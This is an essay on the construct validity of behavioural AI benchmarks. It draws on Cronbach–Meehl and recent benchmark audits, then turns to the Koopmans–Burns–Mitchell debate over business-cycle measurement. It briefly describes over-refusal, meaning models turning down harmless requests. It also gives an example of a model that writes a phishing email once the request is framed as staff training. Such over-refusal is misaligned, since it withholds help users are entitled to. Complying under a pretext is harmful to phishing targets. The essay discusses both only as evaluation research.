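# Are behavioural AI evaluations measurement without theory?

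## What a test score needs before it can be read as a measurement

A behavioural evaluation judges an AI model by its outputs or actions, without looking at its internal workings. Developers, researchers and regulators use these evaluations to compare models, follow progress and decide where a model is safe to use. They mostly read the scores as measurements of either what a model can do or what it is inclined to do. Whether there is enough theory behind the scores to support that reading is in dispute. The complaint that there is not is called "measurement without theory", a phrase the economist Tjalling Koopmans used in 1947 to criticise the business cycle statistics of Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell.

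*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, to show how far a claim can go beyond its evidence. Suppose a system correctly answers 15 of 20 olympiad problems. The narrowest claim is that it solved 75 per cent of these problems on this occasion, which could be wrong only through a marking error. A broader claim is that it will also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook. That may well be false, but anyone with the textbook can check. The broadest claim is that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Marking its answers can't settle this, and human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

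Such scores usually come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model earns a point when its final answer matches the key exactly. Researchers often use benchmark scores to represent a *capability*, which is what a model can do. A capability shows in how the model's success changes as tasks get harder. A single average would hide the fact that a model solves every two-step problem but only half of the eight-step ones. A *propensity* is what a model is inclined to do, and it shows in how behaviour changes with incentives and circumstances. For example, a model may refuse to write a phishing email for a stranger but comply once the request mentions staff training, even though it is equally able to write a convincing one in both conversations.

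Reasoning and honesty are *constructs*, properties that testers can't observe directly and try to infer from test results. Accuracy on the exercises in one textbook is not a construct, because it can be counted. *Reliability* is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. If the olympiad system scored 15 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday under identical settings, neither number would be much use. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts some outcome outside the test, whatever the test measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but may use a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about. *Construct validity* is how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the named construct. If many errors on a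 test of mathematical competence come from misreading the questions, a low score may partly reflect poor reading rather than weak mathematics. A test can be reliable and predict outcomes well without measuring the construct it is named for.

### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl were writing for testers who had no accepted standard to check their tests against. A multiple-choice spelling test can be checked against dictation, but a test of anxiety has no comparable standard. Their worked example is a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, it is enough to report that correlation and the conditions of the study. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires further studies, because X might equally measure academic ambition. In the example, X correlates 0.45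 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

More generally, a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of such laws a *nomological network*. Some of the laws link observable quantities to one another, some link constructs to observables, and some link constructs to other constructs. At least a few must involve observable quantities, or the construct has no scientific standing. A test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores fit the network's laws about anxiety. People who accept different networks therefore cannot share a validation. If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggression and another counts only open assault, the same evidence can convince the first that a test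 works and the second that it does not. A sparse network also leaves its constructs vague, and Cronbach and Meehl conceded that psychology worked with "crude, half-explicit formulations".

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, rather than of the test itself. On their argument-based view, whoever interprets or uses the score must defend that reading or use with stated evidence and assumptions, and Messick included the ethical consequences of using the score in that defence. The olympiad score needs only a short argument to support the forecast about linear algebra, but a very long one to support the claim about expert reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues set the standard of evidence by how far the claim goes beyond what was counted.

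Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler criterion in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this criterion because heat makes mercury expand. Correlations alone don't make a test valid, however rich their pattern. Borsboom and colleagues therefore asked researchers to study the processes by which the attribute affects the score instead of how it relates to other attributes.

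### Which account suits language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account over the causal one. Freiesleben objects that nobody has made clear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the internals of models have found mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, but Freiesleben judges this too little to establish an inner attribute as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal account could conclude that capability benchmarks measure nothing, which Freiesleben finds too strict because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. The defender could instead identify the capability with the behaviour itself. But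 doing well on one kind of task does not cause doing well on another, so this leaves only a web of associations, which a nomological network already provides.

The complaint against the argument-based view is that it offers little help in working out what the construct is. Freiesleben notes that Kane himself falls back on nomological networks when the claim concerns a theoretical construct.

Freiesleben proposes four steps. Researchers first write down a network. Freiesleben suggests starting from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition in which narrow tasks make up broad abilities such as reasoning, and a general factor connects the broad abilities. They then build a test for each narrow task and check that independent tests of the same task agree. Next they combine the task scores into a score for reasoning and check whether it correlates with, say, working memory and is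 independent of emotional intelligence, as the network implies. Where theory and data conflict, they revise one or the other, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben answers such doubts by citing a practical advantage of testing language models. Psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can give a language model as many as they like.

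In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, using about 1,050 hours of processor time. They dropped eight benchmarks that no longer separated the models or that ranked them inconsistently, labelled the rest by concept, and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. If the labels identified distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should have agreed with each other more than a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark. Often they did not. The team also tried to predict individual answers, first from a single ability shared by a pair of benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. For reasoning paired with knowledge, using separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was 0.016 for pairs of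 reasoning benchmarks, so the two labels did not correspond to separate abilities in the models' answers.

Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly, and some pairs correlated negatively. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or a second language model as judge) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as well as the concept being tested did. The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept.

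The results supported one pair of labels well, refusal and over-refusal. Test builders introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, a failing that ordinary refusal tests miss. Models that scored high on one kind of test tended to score low on the other. Treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair. So the method can find a real distinction when the tests were built to capture it.

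This gives networks only limited support, because Desai and colleagues had none to test. The benchmark papers were often too vague about their concepts to supply one, so the team sorted benchmarks by the short phrases the papers used to describe them. The overlap between reasoning and knowledge does not by itself contradict the theory that Freiesleben recommends, since a general factor implies positive correlations among all the broad abilities. The overlap would count as a failure only if the network specified how much more closely reasoning tests should correlate with each other than with knowledge tests. Freiesleben's worked example gives the direction of two relationships but not their sizes. A network that loose would be compatible with most possible results, especially if researchers always blamed the benchmarks for any mismatch.

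The weak agreement among safety tests is also ambiguous. The tests may be bad, or "bias" may refer to several unrelated things, and correlations alone cannot show which. To explain odd results, Desai and colleagues went back to the questions and asked how a model might arrive at each answer, which is the kind of inquiry Borsboom and colleagues called for. Freiesleben grants that the network must at least fit the data, but considers this only a partial justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. That seems right. A network is a good way to catch a mislabelled test, and researchers can now feasibly build one, but passing this check does not establish what produced the scores.

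### Three meanings of "theory"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "theory", which has several meanings. A theory behind a test may be a *definition of the construct*, which settles, for example, what counts as reasoning. It may be a *measurement model*, a stated account, usually an equation, of how the construct produces the recorded scores. The best-known family of these models is item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Or it may be a *causal account of the behaviour*, which explains what in the AI model and the task produces the answer.

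An evaluation can have one of these without the others. GSM8K has a workable definition, but its score is a plain percentage, with no model of how ability turns into correct answers. Desai and colleagues estimated a shared ability across reasoning and knowledge benchmarks using an equation that predicts answers well enough, but nobody has defined that ability. Researchers who trace how a language model adds two numbers have the beginnings of a causal account but no test of arithmetic.

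A measure can be good before anyone has a causal account of how it works, if it brings order to what people observe. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the thermometer was first accepted because its readings roughly matched what people felt, observers agreed on them, and they made other facts, such as the melting points of materials, more regular. In their account, the kinetic theory, which explains why mercury expands with heat, came last.

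### How benchmark builders work

Definitions seem to be the easiest kind of theory to supply, but Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on evaluation as a problem for social science, that AI researchers tend to skip them. They borrow a scheme with four levels from political science. The first level is the background concept, which covers all the meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things one can observe. The third is the instruments, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, one would first choose the groups and list linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating people with animals or with a disease. One would then write instructions for annotators, who count the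 patterns.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, gave broad definitions and left crowdworkers to fill in the rest, including whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Benchmarks for mathematical reasoning do somewhat better, though one starts from problem-solving ability and another from possible contributions to mathematical research. When researchers skip the definition, nobody can argue about it. A disabled person who objects to the choice of patterns, for example, can dispute a list of them but can hardly dispute a scoring script.

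In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how common such gaps are. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published no later than 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

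Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions concerned contested phenomena, such as "harmlessness", that have no settled meaning. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2 per cent reused material from human exams or other existing sources. Only 16.0 per cent included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so for the rest a reader cannot tell whether a small lead is more than noise. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4 per cent, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks were realistic. Results were compared with another benchmark of something similar in 35.2 per cent, the minimum that Cronbach and Meehl's method would require.

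These figures are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same article, on a sample of 46, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect). The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out the tests that AI companies build and publish themselves. Bean and colleagues judge individual benchmarks more favourably than their totals suggest. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably inflated later scores. Their reservations are about using it as a test of logical reasoning.

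People read more into scores than the tests support because they have decisions to make. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are among the indicators for classing a model as a systemic risk, which brings heavier obligations for its developer. Companies use scores to direct money and further training, and buyers use them to choose between products. The published record gives all of them little to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the sampling settings, and that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the audit's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases.

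Four questions help to assess any such number, whether it describes an economy, a human body or a language model. What did people record? What property did they say the number measured? What connected the record to that property? What happened when somebody checked the number, or when conditions changed?

BBQ is a widely used benchmark of social bias, and often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A model's score is the share of multiple-choice questions it gets right. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, the question is which of them is strong, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Treating the score as a measurement of bias assumes that a model which picks John does so because of a stereotype, but a model that reads carelessly might pick John too. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation between model rankings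 on BBQ accuracy and rankings on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the average correlation with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

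## Burns and Mitchell's business cycle measures and Koopmans's objection

A BBQ score can mix bias with careless reading, and Koopmans saw a similar problem in Burns and Mitchell's business cycle statistics. At the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, they had measured how coke production, share prices and hundreds of other quantities move as the economy expands and contracts. Koopmans objected that each movement resulted jointly from many people's decisions, and that Burns and Mitchell had not tried to separate one kind of decision from another.

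Mitchell founded the Bureau in 1920 and spent most of his career on business cycles. In *Measuring Business Cycles*, Burns and Mitchell (1946) set out to observe past cycles as closely as they could before trying again to explain them. *Measurement Without Theory* (Koopmans, 1947) quotes the definition that guided them. It defines a business cycle as a fluctuation in the total economic activity of a nation that organises its work mainly in business enterprises. Many activities expand at about the same time, then many contract, and a revival leads into the next expansion. The sequence recurs at irregular intervals. A cycle lasts from just over a year to ten or twelve years and does not divide into shorter cycles of a similar kind and nearly the same size. Burns and Mitchell were prepared to revise this definition if it did not fit the records.

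### From monthly figures to a typical cycle

Mitchell (1951) later gave the plainest account of the method, in *Our Methods of Measuring Cyclical Behavior*. The Bureau's staff removed seasonal variation from each series, then looked for waves of the right length and marked the month of each trough and peak. They called the stretch from one trough to the next a *specific cycle*, because it belonged to that series alone. More than 95 per cent of about 830 American series had such cycles. Transit rides in New York City were an exception, since they fell noticeably only in very hard times.

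Burns and Mitchell next dated the cycle of the economy as a whole. They had no single series, such as national income, that they trusted and that went back far enough, so they looked for periods in which the turning points of many specific cycles clustered, using the records of financial journalists and earlier statisticians as a first guide. Within each cluster they chose the month in which they judged general business activity to have been highest or lowest. These months were the *reference dates*, and the stretch between two reference troughs was a *reference cycle*. The American list had 21 cycles between 1854 and 1938, the shortest lasting 29 months and the longest 99. Mitchell called the dates tentative and admitted that "general business activity" was a fuzzy concept. But he pointed out that the search for clusters tested whether there were business cycles in the sense of the definition,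 since there would have been none if the turning points had been scattered evenly over the years.

An invented series illustrates the next step. Suppose brickmakers ship these amounts in 17 successive months, in thousands of tonnes after seasonal adjustment: 170, 150, 160, 180, 190, 210, 220, 240, 260, 250, 230, 200, 180, 170, 160, 150, 170. The troughs are in months 2 and 16 and the peak is in month 9, so the specific cycle lasts 14 months. Average shipments over the cycle are 200. Burns and Mitchell would express each month as a percentage of that average, which they called a *cycle relative*, so the peak month becomes 130. Using percentages let them compare bricks with bond yields. It also removed growth between cycles, but not growth within a cycle.

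Burns and Mitchell then divided the cycle into nine stages. Stages I, V and IX are three-month averages centred on the first trough, the peak and the last trough. The other six divide the expansion and the contraction into thirds each.

| Stage | Part of the cycle | Months | Average shipments | Cycle relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | First trough | 1–3 | 160 | 80 |
| II | Expansion, first third | 3–4 | 170 | 85 |
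| III | Expansion, middle third | 5–6 | 200 | 100 |
| IV | Expansion, last third | 7–8 | 230 | 115 |
| V | Peak | 8–10 | 250 | 125 |
| VI | Contraction, first third | 10–11 | 240 | 120 |
| VII | Contraction, middle third | 12–13 | 190 | 95 |
| VIII | Contraction, last third | 14–15 | 165 | 82.5 |
| IX | Last trough | 15–17 | 160 | 80 |

The *amplitude* of the rise is stage V minus stage I, or 45 points, and the fall is also 45 points. Each took seven months, so shipments rose and then fell by about 6.4 points a month.

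Repeating the calculation with the reference dates shows how bricks move with the rest of the economy. If business in general also has its troughs in months 2 and 16 but doesn't peak until month 11, stage V covers months 10 to 12, when brick shipments are already falling, and its relative is only 113.3. The rise shrinks from 45 points to 33.3. A gap like this between the two patterns is a sign that an industry's turning points differ from those of business in general.

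The *index of conformity* measures how regularly a series follows the business cycle, whatever the size of its movements. A series gets +100 for each reference expansion in which it rises, −100 for each in which it falls and 0 for no change, and the index is the average of these scores. If brick shipments rose in three expansions and fell in a fourth, their index would be +50. The index for contractions reverses the signs. A third index compares the speed of movement in the two phases, so that a fast-growing industry that only slows down in contractions still counts as conforming. The results differed a good deal between series. Industrial production scored +100 on all three indexes, while the visible supply of wheat scored 0, −12 and −10.

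*Preliminary Sketch of the Statistical Analysis* (Burns and Mitchell, 1946) takes as its example American coke production, which went through five specific cycles between 1914 and 1932. On average, production rose by 57.2 per cent of its cycle average and fell by 62.7 per cent, and it scored +100 for conformity throughout. The timing of its peaks was less regular. Coke peaked seven months after business in general in 1920 and eight months before it in 1926. Over the five cycles these differences nearly cancelled, leaving an average lead of 0.2 months. Burns and Mitchell printed the average deviation, 3.4 months, beneath that figure, so readers can see how much the timing varied from cycle to cycle.

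They applied the procedure to more than a thousand series from four countries. It was therefore quite clear what they recorded, and anyone with the dates and the monthly figures could repeat the arithmetic. But they wanted to measure the cyclical behaviour *characteristic* of each activity. To infer this from what they recorded, they relied on their definition of a cycle and the expectation that averaging over many cycles would bring out their common features and reduce the peculiarities of single ones. Nothing in the calculation depended on why coke producers cut their output.

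### Choosing what to observe

Koopmans belonged to the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago that wanted to describe the whole economy with a system of equations. He began his review with astronomy. Tycho Brahe had measured the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler used the measurements to find simple laws that predicted later positions. Isaac Newton then showed that Kepler's laws follow from the law of gravitation. Koopmans granted that Newton's law is also a regularity in observations, but he considered it more fundamental because it concerns a simple property of all matter and so explains motion on earth as well as in the sky.

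Koopmans thought Burns and Mitchell had made an important contribution to the "Kepler stage" of economics, but he doubted that economists should wait for a Newton. Newton could draw on Galileo's experiments as well as Kepler's laws. Economists can rarely experiment, and never on a whole economy just to establish a scientific truth, so they cannot change one cause at a time and watch what follows. But they know more about people than Kepler knew about matter. They can ask consumers and business owners about their motives, observe what they do, and consult their own experience. Koopmans wanted economists to use this knowledge from the start and to pursue the Kepler and Newton stages together.

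Koopmans first argued that even choosing what to observe requires theory. When Burns and Mitchell tested whether business cycles had changed over the decades, they used seven American series: pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars, railway bond yields, the interest rate on call money (loans the lender can recall at any time), railway share prices, the number of shares traded and bank clearings adjusted for prices. They justified the choice in a few lines, saying that theorists stressed these processes and that the records were long. Koopmans replied that large swings in call money rates may hardly matter if total employment is steady, and that a drop in machinery production is less serious if consumer goods production rises to offset it. The choice of series depends on how fluctuations come about and whom they harm, and he wanted Burns and Mitchell to defend their choice on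 those grounds.

Koopmans found the same gap in the measures. Burns and Mitchell reported that manufacturers' stocks of raw materials tend to rise and fall with the business cycle, while their stocks of finished goods tend to move the opposite way. Koopmans called this highly interesting and would have asked next what manufacturers were trying to do. Burns and Mitchell instead turned to formal rules for classing a series as positive or inverted.

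Fucidji and Neris, in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell's Economic Methodology*, think this first argument is unfair. Mitchell had surveyed nine theories of the business cycle in an earlier book, and they say that he and Burns took their variables from that literature. This is a reasonable answer to the view that the two collected numbers blindly, but readers of the 1946 book still can't check the choice of seven series, because the book leaves out the reasons for it.

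Koopmans also noticed that using one set of reference cycle dates for every series assumes a single background pattern to which each series responds in its own way. He compared this assumption with the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis of a single mental factor common to all abilities. He thought the assumption might be a good first approximation, as circular orbits had been for the planets.

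The statistician Edwin Wilson had thought of the comparison long before. In *The Economic Naturalist* (Wilson, 1952), he recalls spending an afternoon with Mitchell some twenty years earlier and suggesting that he try factor analysis, the method psychologists used to isolate a general factor from a set of tests. Wilson doubted that it would be worth the work, and he found no sign of it in Burns and Mitchell's book. The Bureau therefore never estimated how much of the movement in its series one common cycle could account for. The conformity indexes give a rough indication, since they show when a series, such as the wheat supply, did not follow the reference dates. But they could not have revealed a second common cycle with different dates.

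### Why a regularity may not survive a new policy

Koopmans's second argument was that governments could not use the results. He thought the most important reason to study fluctuations was to predict what a given policy would do. He argued that this requires *structural equations*, each of which describes one underlying behaviour or mechanism, such as how much people buy at each price. The figures economists collect usually reflect several of these equations at once, and a regularity in the figures will last as long as all of those equations stay the same. Koopmans thought it fairly safe to assume that one pattern of behaviour would be stable for a time, but much riskier to assume this of a whole system, because tastes, technology and laws change. He therefore called a regularity that nobody has traced to its sources "an instrument of unknown reliability".

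A market for a single good is enough to show the difficulty. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, uses one with letters in place of numbers. Let P be the price and Q the quantity sold:

Demand: Q = 100 − P + u

Supply: Q = 20 + P + v

Buyers take one unit less for each unit that the price rises, and sellers offer one more. The terms u and v are shocks that nobody observes, such as a change of fashion or a strike. They average zero, are independent of each other and have equal variance. The price settles where demand equals supply, which gives

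P = 40 + (u − v)/2 and Q = 60 + (u + v)/2.

Now suppose that each shock is either +10 or −10, and that all four combinations are equally common.

| Demand shock u | Supply shock v | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 40 | 70 |
| +10 | −10 | 50 | 60 |
| −10 | +10 | 30 | 60 |
| −10 | −10 | 40 | 50 |

The four points form a diamond, so an economist who regresses quantity on price gets a slope of 0, although the true slopes are −1 for demand and +1 for supply. More data from the same market would give the same slope.

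In general, the slope of this regression is the variance of u minus the variance of v, divided by their sum. If demand shocks had three times the variance of supply shocks, the slope would be +0.5. If nearly all the shocks were to supply, it would be close to −1, the slope of the demand curve. The slope therefore reflects the mixture of shocks as well as the behaviour of buyers and sellers. It can stay the same for decades if the mixture does, then change when the mixture changes, even if buyers and sellers behave as before.

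Suppose the government now taxes sellers 10 per unit. Sellers respond to what they keep, P − 10, so on average supply becomes Q = 10 + P. Setting this equal to demand, 100 − P, gives an average price of 45 and an average quantity of 55, compared with 40 and 60 before the tax. Someone relying on the regression would wrongly predict that sales stay at 60 whatever happens to the price.

Koopmans called this the problem of *identification*, which is the question of whether the data and the stated assumptions are enough to determine one underlying relation. He imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. If the prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, with these numbers he gets Q = 73.3 − P/3 plus a shock. If he adds two fifths of demand to three fifths of supply, he gets Q = 52 + P/5 plus a shock. The first slopes down like a demand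 curve and the second slopes up like a supply curve. Both hold exactly for every observation that the true equations produced, so a good fit cannot show whether an equation is a true one or a mixture.

Knowing something about the shocks could help distinguish the true equations from the false ones. The two false equations share u and v, so their shocks are correlated, and an economist who knew that the true shocks were independent would reject the pair. Correlations alone would not rule out other candidates, such as slopes of −2 and +0.5. If the economist also knew that the shocks had equal variance, only −1 and +1 would remain. But independence and equal variance are claims about how the figures were generated, and the economist needs some reason to believe them.

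Koopmans's better-known solution is to find an observed factor that shifts only one of the curves. His example is rainfall, which affects the supply of a crop but does not directly affect how much people want to buy at a given price. If a wet season adds 20 to supply, average supply becomes Q = 40 + P, and the market settles on average at a price of 30 and a quantity of 70. Compared with a dry season, the price is 10 lower and the quantity 10 higher. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1, the true slope of demand. The unobserved shocks average out as long as they are unrelated to rainfall.

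The economist can't estimate the slope of supply from changes in rainfall, because every point they produce lies on the demand curve. She can estimate it from something that shifts demand alone, such as consumers' income. If higher incomes add 20 to demand, the average price in dry seasons rises from 40 to 50 and the average quantity from 60 to 70, which gives a supply slope of +1. With both slopes, she can calculate in advance that a tax of 10 will reduce sales by 5.

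This all depends on rainfall being in the right equation. Suppose that rain also keeps shoppers at home and reduces demand by 10. Wet seasons then have an average price of 25 and an average quantity of 65. The same division gives a slope of −1/3, which is wrong, and an economist could not detect the error from the two averages. Koopmans himself said that what an economist learns in this way depends on the model being valid.

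### What the averages throw away

Koopmans's third argument was that Burns and Mitchell used their data wastefully. The coke series contains 240 monthly figures but only five specific cycles, so there are only five amplitudes to compare when testing whether coke cycles had become more violent.

Koopmans had a reason to distrust such comparisons even where there were more cycles. In the models he favoured, this month's output depends partly on last month's, so shocks accumulate. If output keeps nine tenths of its gap from normal each month, a shock of 10 still leaves a gap of 5.3 after six months. The same equation can therefore produce a long boom from a run of small shocks in one direction and a short boom from a mixed run, so we should expect cycles to vary, and this variation hides any real change in behaviour. The monthly figures are more useful here because they contain 239 pairs of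 successive months from which to estimate the fraction of the gap that remains each month.

This bore on a result that had surprised Burns and Mitchell. Their seven series covered a period of great change in economic organisation, yet they found only slight signs of change in the cycles, and these were hard to distinguish from apparently random differences between one cycle and the next. Koopmans suspected that weak tests were part of the reason. The tests also made no use of known outside events, such as wars and new economic policies, which could have explained some of the variation.

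Koopmans also criticised the nine stages. Burns and Mitchell placed a peak at the highest point of a series, and chance is more likely to have raised the highest month than any other. The average for stage V, the peak, is therefore too high and the averages at the troughs are too low, which makes turning points look sharper than they are. This matters for theory because rounded peaks suggest an economy swinging about a natural level, while sharp ones suggest growth that runs into a limit, such as full capacity. Burns and Mitchell knew of this bias but thought it small except in erratic series. Koopmans disagreed about its size, though he accepted other evidence in their book that many peaks were sharp.

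Extracting more from the data requires a probability model, which states how chance enters each equation. The Cowles economists took this approach from Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), which treats economic models as statistical hypotheses. Koopmans admitted that some of the assumptions cannot be tested on the same data, and that the conclusions hold only if those assumptions do. He accepted these limitations in return for richer and more precise conclusions.

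### Vining's defence

Mitchell died in October 1948 without replying. Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the Bureau's research staff, answered for him in May 1949, in an exchange that Fucidji and Neris quote at length. Vining wrote that Koopmans had judged a work of discovery by the standards of testing and estimation, when Burns and Mitchell were still finding out which hypotheses were worth testing and had little use for advanced methods of estimation. He agreed that no competent observer looks at the world without some hypothesis in mind, so the presence or absence of theory was not really the issue.

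Vining also used Haavelmo's work to criticise Koopmans. Haavelmo had listed four problems of empirical research: building a model from relations that stay constant when circumstances change, testing theories, estimating quantities and predicting. Vining thought that economists had not solved the first and that Koopmans had skipped to the last two.

Vining also disagreed with Koopmans about the unit of study. Koopmans wanted to start from the decisions of consumers and firms. Vining thought it conceivable that the aggregate "has an existence apart from its constituent particles" and behaves in ways that can't be deduced from their behaviour. Biologists study organisms without first deriving them from molecules, and a student of trade fluctuations might study an economy the same way. If so, economists should look for regularities in the whole economy, and knowing individual motives would not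 be enough to explain them.

Vining then argued that the theory Koopmans offered was thin. It specified the mathematical form of a good theory but little of its economic content. It assumed that people have fixed motives and that their decisions fit together in a general equilibrium, though economists such as Frank Knight and Thorstein Veblen had quite different conceptions of economic life. Such a model might turn out to be just what economics needed, but nobody had shown this. Until somebody did, Vining thought it unnecessarily restrictive to insist that everyone use it, and he mocked Koopmans as a commissar of research. He also doubted that studies should be judged solely by their usefulness to governments.

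Koopmans replied that economists have an advantage over physicists, who were long able to doubt that molecules existed. Economists are themselves some of the "molecules" of economic life and can learn about the others through interviews, questionnaires and even small experiments. His basic assumption was that people's decisions have a fairly persistent relation to the information they are based on, at least on average over a group. He denied being dogmatic about the form of the equations, but he insisted that a hypothesis should be compared with clearly stated alternatives, since otherwise nobody can know whether it is better than they are. He saw no reason to give up basic economic ideas before experience had contradicted them.

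In a rejoinder, Vining accused Koopmans of the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what holds for the parts must hold for the whole. He again asked for evidence, questioning why research should begin with structural equations and whether anyone had shown that they were more stable than the regularities the Bureau was finding. Without an answer, he wrote, the Cowles economists were exploring logical possibilities rather than making predictions.

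### Who was right

Koopmans was right about identification, and Vining never really answered him. Predicting the effect of a tax requires the slopes of demand and supply, which averages over past cycles do not contain. Vining replied that research may have other purposes, which is true. But the question was whether a regularity could be trusted once conditions changed, and that matters as much to a scientist as to a minister. Even Fucidji and Neris, who side with Vining on most of the dispute, think he missed the point here.

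Vining was right that Koopmans could offer a standard but not yet a result. The economist Milton Friedman, a former student of both Burns and Mitchell, saw the same weakness. Dimand and Rivot (2020), in *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School*, quote a memorandum in which Friedman advised the Rockefeller Foundation that the Cowles approach deserved a fair trial, but that the Commission should say in advance what it would count as failure. Edmond Malinvaud, an econometrician who might have been expected to favour Koopmans, judged in retrospect in 1972 that Vining's defence was entirely well founded, because the probability approach had as yet produced nothing tangible. This matters because, as the example of the rain that keeps shoppers at home shows, a structural equation with a mistaken assumption is also an instrument of unknown reliability, and it may be harder to distrust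 because it looks like an explanation.

The dispute about the unit of study seems to me less deep than either man made it sound.

The market demand curve in the example is already an aggregate, and Koopmans asked only for relations that persist on average over a group. Vining could well be right that some regularities in a whole economy are stable even though nobody can derive them from individual decisions. But anyone who relies on such a regularity still has to show that it holds when policy changes, and the Bureau's tests for change were too weak to show this.

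Both men accepted that every observer starts with some theory when choosing what to observe. Koopmans had the better case for writing that theory down, since other people can then dispute it. His charge that working without a model wastes information holds only for someone who has a roughly correct model, because the extra information comes partly from the model's assumptions.

Vining's case for discovery was also sound. Wilson compared Mitchell to a naturalist and thought that patiently applying simple methods was good science while people are still finding out what to measure. The contrast between raw materials and finished goods supports this. Burns and Mitchell found it by classifying series, and it gave Koopmans, who thought it highly interesting, something definite to ask manufacturers about.

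## What happened to business cycle measurement after 1947

Most academic economists sided with Koopmans. David Glasner, in *T. C. Koopmans Demolishes the Phillips Curve as a Guide to Policy*, credits Koopmans's review with largely ending the Bureau's role as a centre of business cycle research. Yet the Bureau still dates American recessions by a descendant of Burns and Mitchell's method, while the large structural models that displaced their work ran into serious trouble in the 1970s. Whether this record vindicates Koopmans depends on what the measurements were used for. Dating recessions, forecasting them and predicting the effects of a policy have required very different amounts of theory. AI benchmark scores have a similar range of uses, from ranking models to predicting how a model will behave after its developer changes it.

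### The Adelmans' test

Burns and Mitchell's measures soon proved useful to the theorists. Adelman and Adelman (1959), in *The Dynamic Properties of the Klein-Goldberger Model*, started from a system of equations of the kind Koopmans had asked for. Lawrence Klein, formerly of the Cowles Commission, and Arthur Goldberger had fitted the equations to American data for 1929 to 1952. The Adelmans let outside factors, such as government spending, follow smooth trends, and solved the equations for a hundred years ahead on an IBM 650 computer. The simulated economy had no cycles, and it recovered from violent disturbances. In one run, described in the lecture slides *Simulation Methods*, government spending fell by 75 per cent for one year. A depression followed at once, but the model returned to its old path after 24 years.

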